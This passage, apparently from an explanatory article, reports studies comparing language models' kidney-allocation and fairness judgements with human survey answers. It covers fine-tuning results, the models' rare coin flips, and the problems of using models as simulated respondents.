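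The models also rarely chose to flip a coin between the patients when given that option, whereas people in McElfresh and colleagues' survey did so in 30% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the coin flip more often than the other models, but still much less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference overall. A doctor who consulted one of these models would therefore see a firm recommendation in cases where many people would rather not choose.

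### What fine-tuning changes

Developers can train an existing model further on survey answers, which is called fine-tuning. *Who Gets the Kidney?* fine-tuned four open models using a survey in which 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients. The models were trained on each person's first 30 answers and tested on the last ten. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each model predicted correctly, first when respondents had to choose a patient and then when they could also flip a coin. The last two rows show conventional statistical models fitted only to the survey.

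| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin flip allowed, before | Coin flip allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |
| Small neural network | | 77 | | 67 |
| Decision tree | | 78 | | 64 |

Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than guessing on forced choices. Fine-tuning improved them considerably and moved their preferences about drinking and dependants towards people's. But a decision tree, which is a series of if-then rules, did about as well as the best fine-tuned model. With only three attributes per patient, the language models' general knowledge seems to have added nothing.

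After fine-tuning, the models also began to flip coins, which none of them had done before. More than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. If people flip a coin 30% of the time, about 70% of coin flips placed at random would fall in cases where the person chose a patient, so the models may have been only slightly better than chance at choosing when to flip.

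Han and colleagues had less success with their pirate data. Phi-4 improved on the questions about acceptable shares, but mainly by giving the most common human answer whether or not the share was fair. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on the questions about swapping fell by more than 40%. The researchers conclude that the available data sets are too small to teach a model people's actual standards.

Part of Phi-4's result may come from the test settings. Where possible, the test used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer every time. Under that setting, a model that had learned the 52–48 split perfectly would still always answer "even". The probabilities that the model assigns to each answer would show whether it had learned the split.

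### Models as stand-ins for respondents

Surveys take time and money, so some researchers propose asking language models to play the respondents. Han and colleagues cite two studies that offer some support for this. In one, by Park and others, simulated people, each based on an interview with a real person, reached roughly 85% accuracy on follow-up tasks. The other found close agreement with human behaviour in games about trust. But the interviews in the first study supplied real people's views, so that study is better evidence for extending what people have said than for replacing them.

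The evidence on allocation is less encouraging. Models agree with people most when people agree with one another, which is where designers least need a survey. Prompting a model with descriptions of different characters doesn't reliably reproduce the range of people's views. When Hosseini and Khanna told models to favour particular kinds of fairness, the models did not do so consistently. In the kidney study, showing a model a few of a person's earlier choices did not recover that person's preferences. The study also cites work by Schröder and colleagues, who found that minor changes in wording could substantially alter the answers even of models trained to mimic human judgements.

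Suppose designers give DeepSeek-R1 the same choice 1,000 times, between a healthy 70-year-old who hardly drinks and a 30-year-old heavy drinker who has had cancer. Based on the kidney study, nearly every answer would favour the younger patient, so the case would pass any reasonable threshold for agreement. But according to the scores fitted to Freedman and colleagues' survey, about 66% of people would choose the older patient.

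Using simulated answers to supply a model's values is also circular. The survey is meant to replace or correct the model's existing tendencies, but here those tendencies produce the answers. If the designers trained their system on the 1,000 replies, they would strengthen DeepSeek-R1's existing preference for youth and could mistake it for public opinion. Using a different model might not help much, since language models learn from similar text and can share the same bias. The result would also have no legitimacy as a public decision, because no member of the public took part.

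Designers could avoid the circularity by surveying people about some cases, fine-tuning a model on their answers and using it to predict answers to the rest. They would need to check its predictions against answers from people who were not in the training data. Han and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for cases with and without human consensus, since a model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on cases where people disagree. Designers could also use a model to test a questionnaire before respondents see it, for example to find ambiguous wording. A mistake at that stage would do limited harm, because people would still give the answers.
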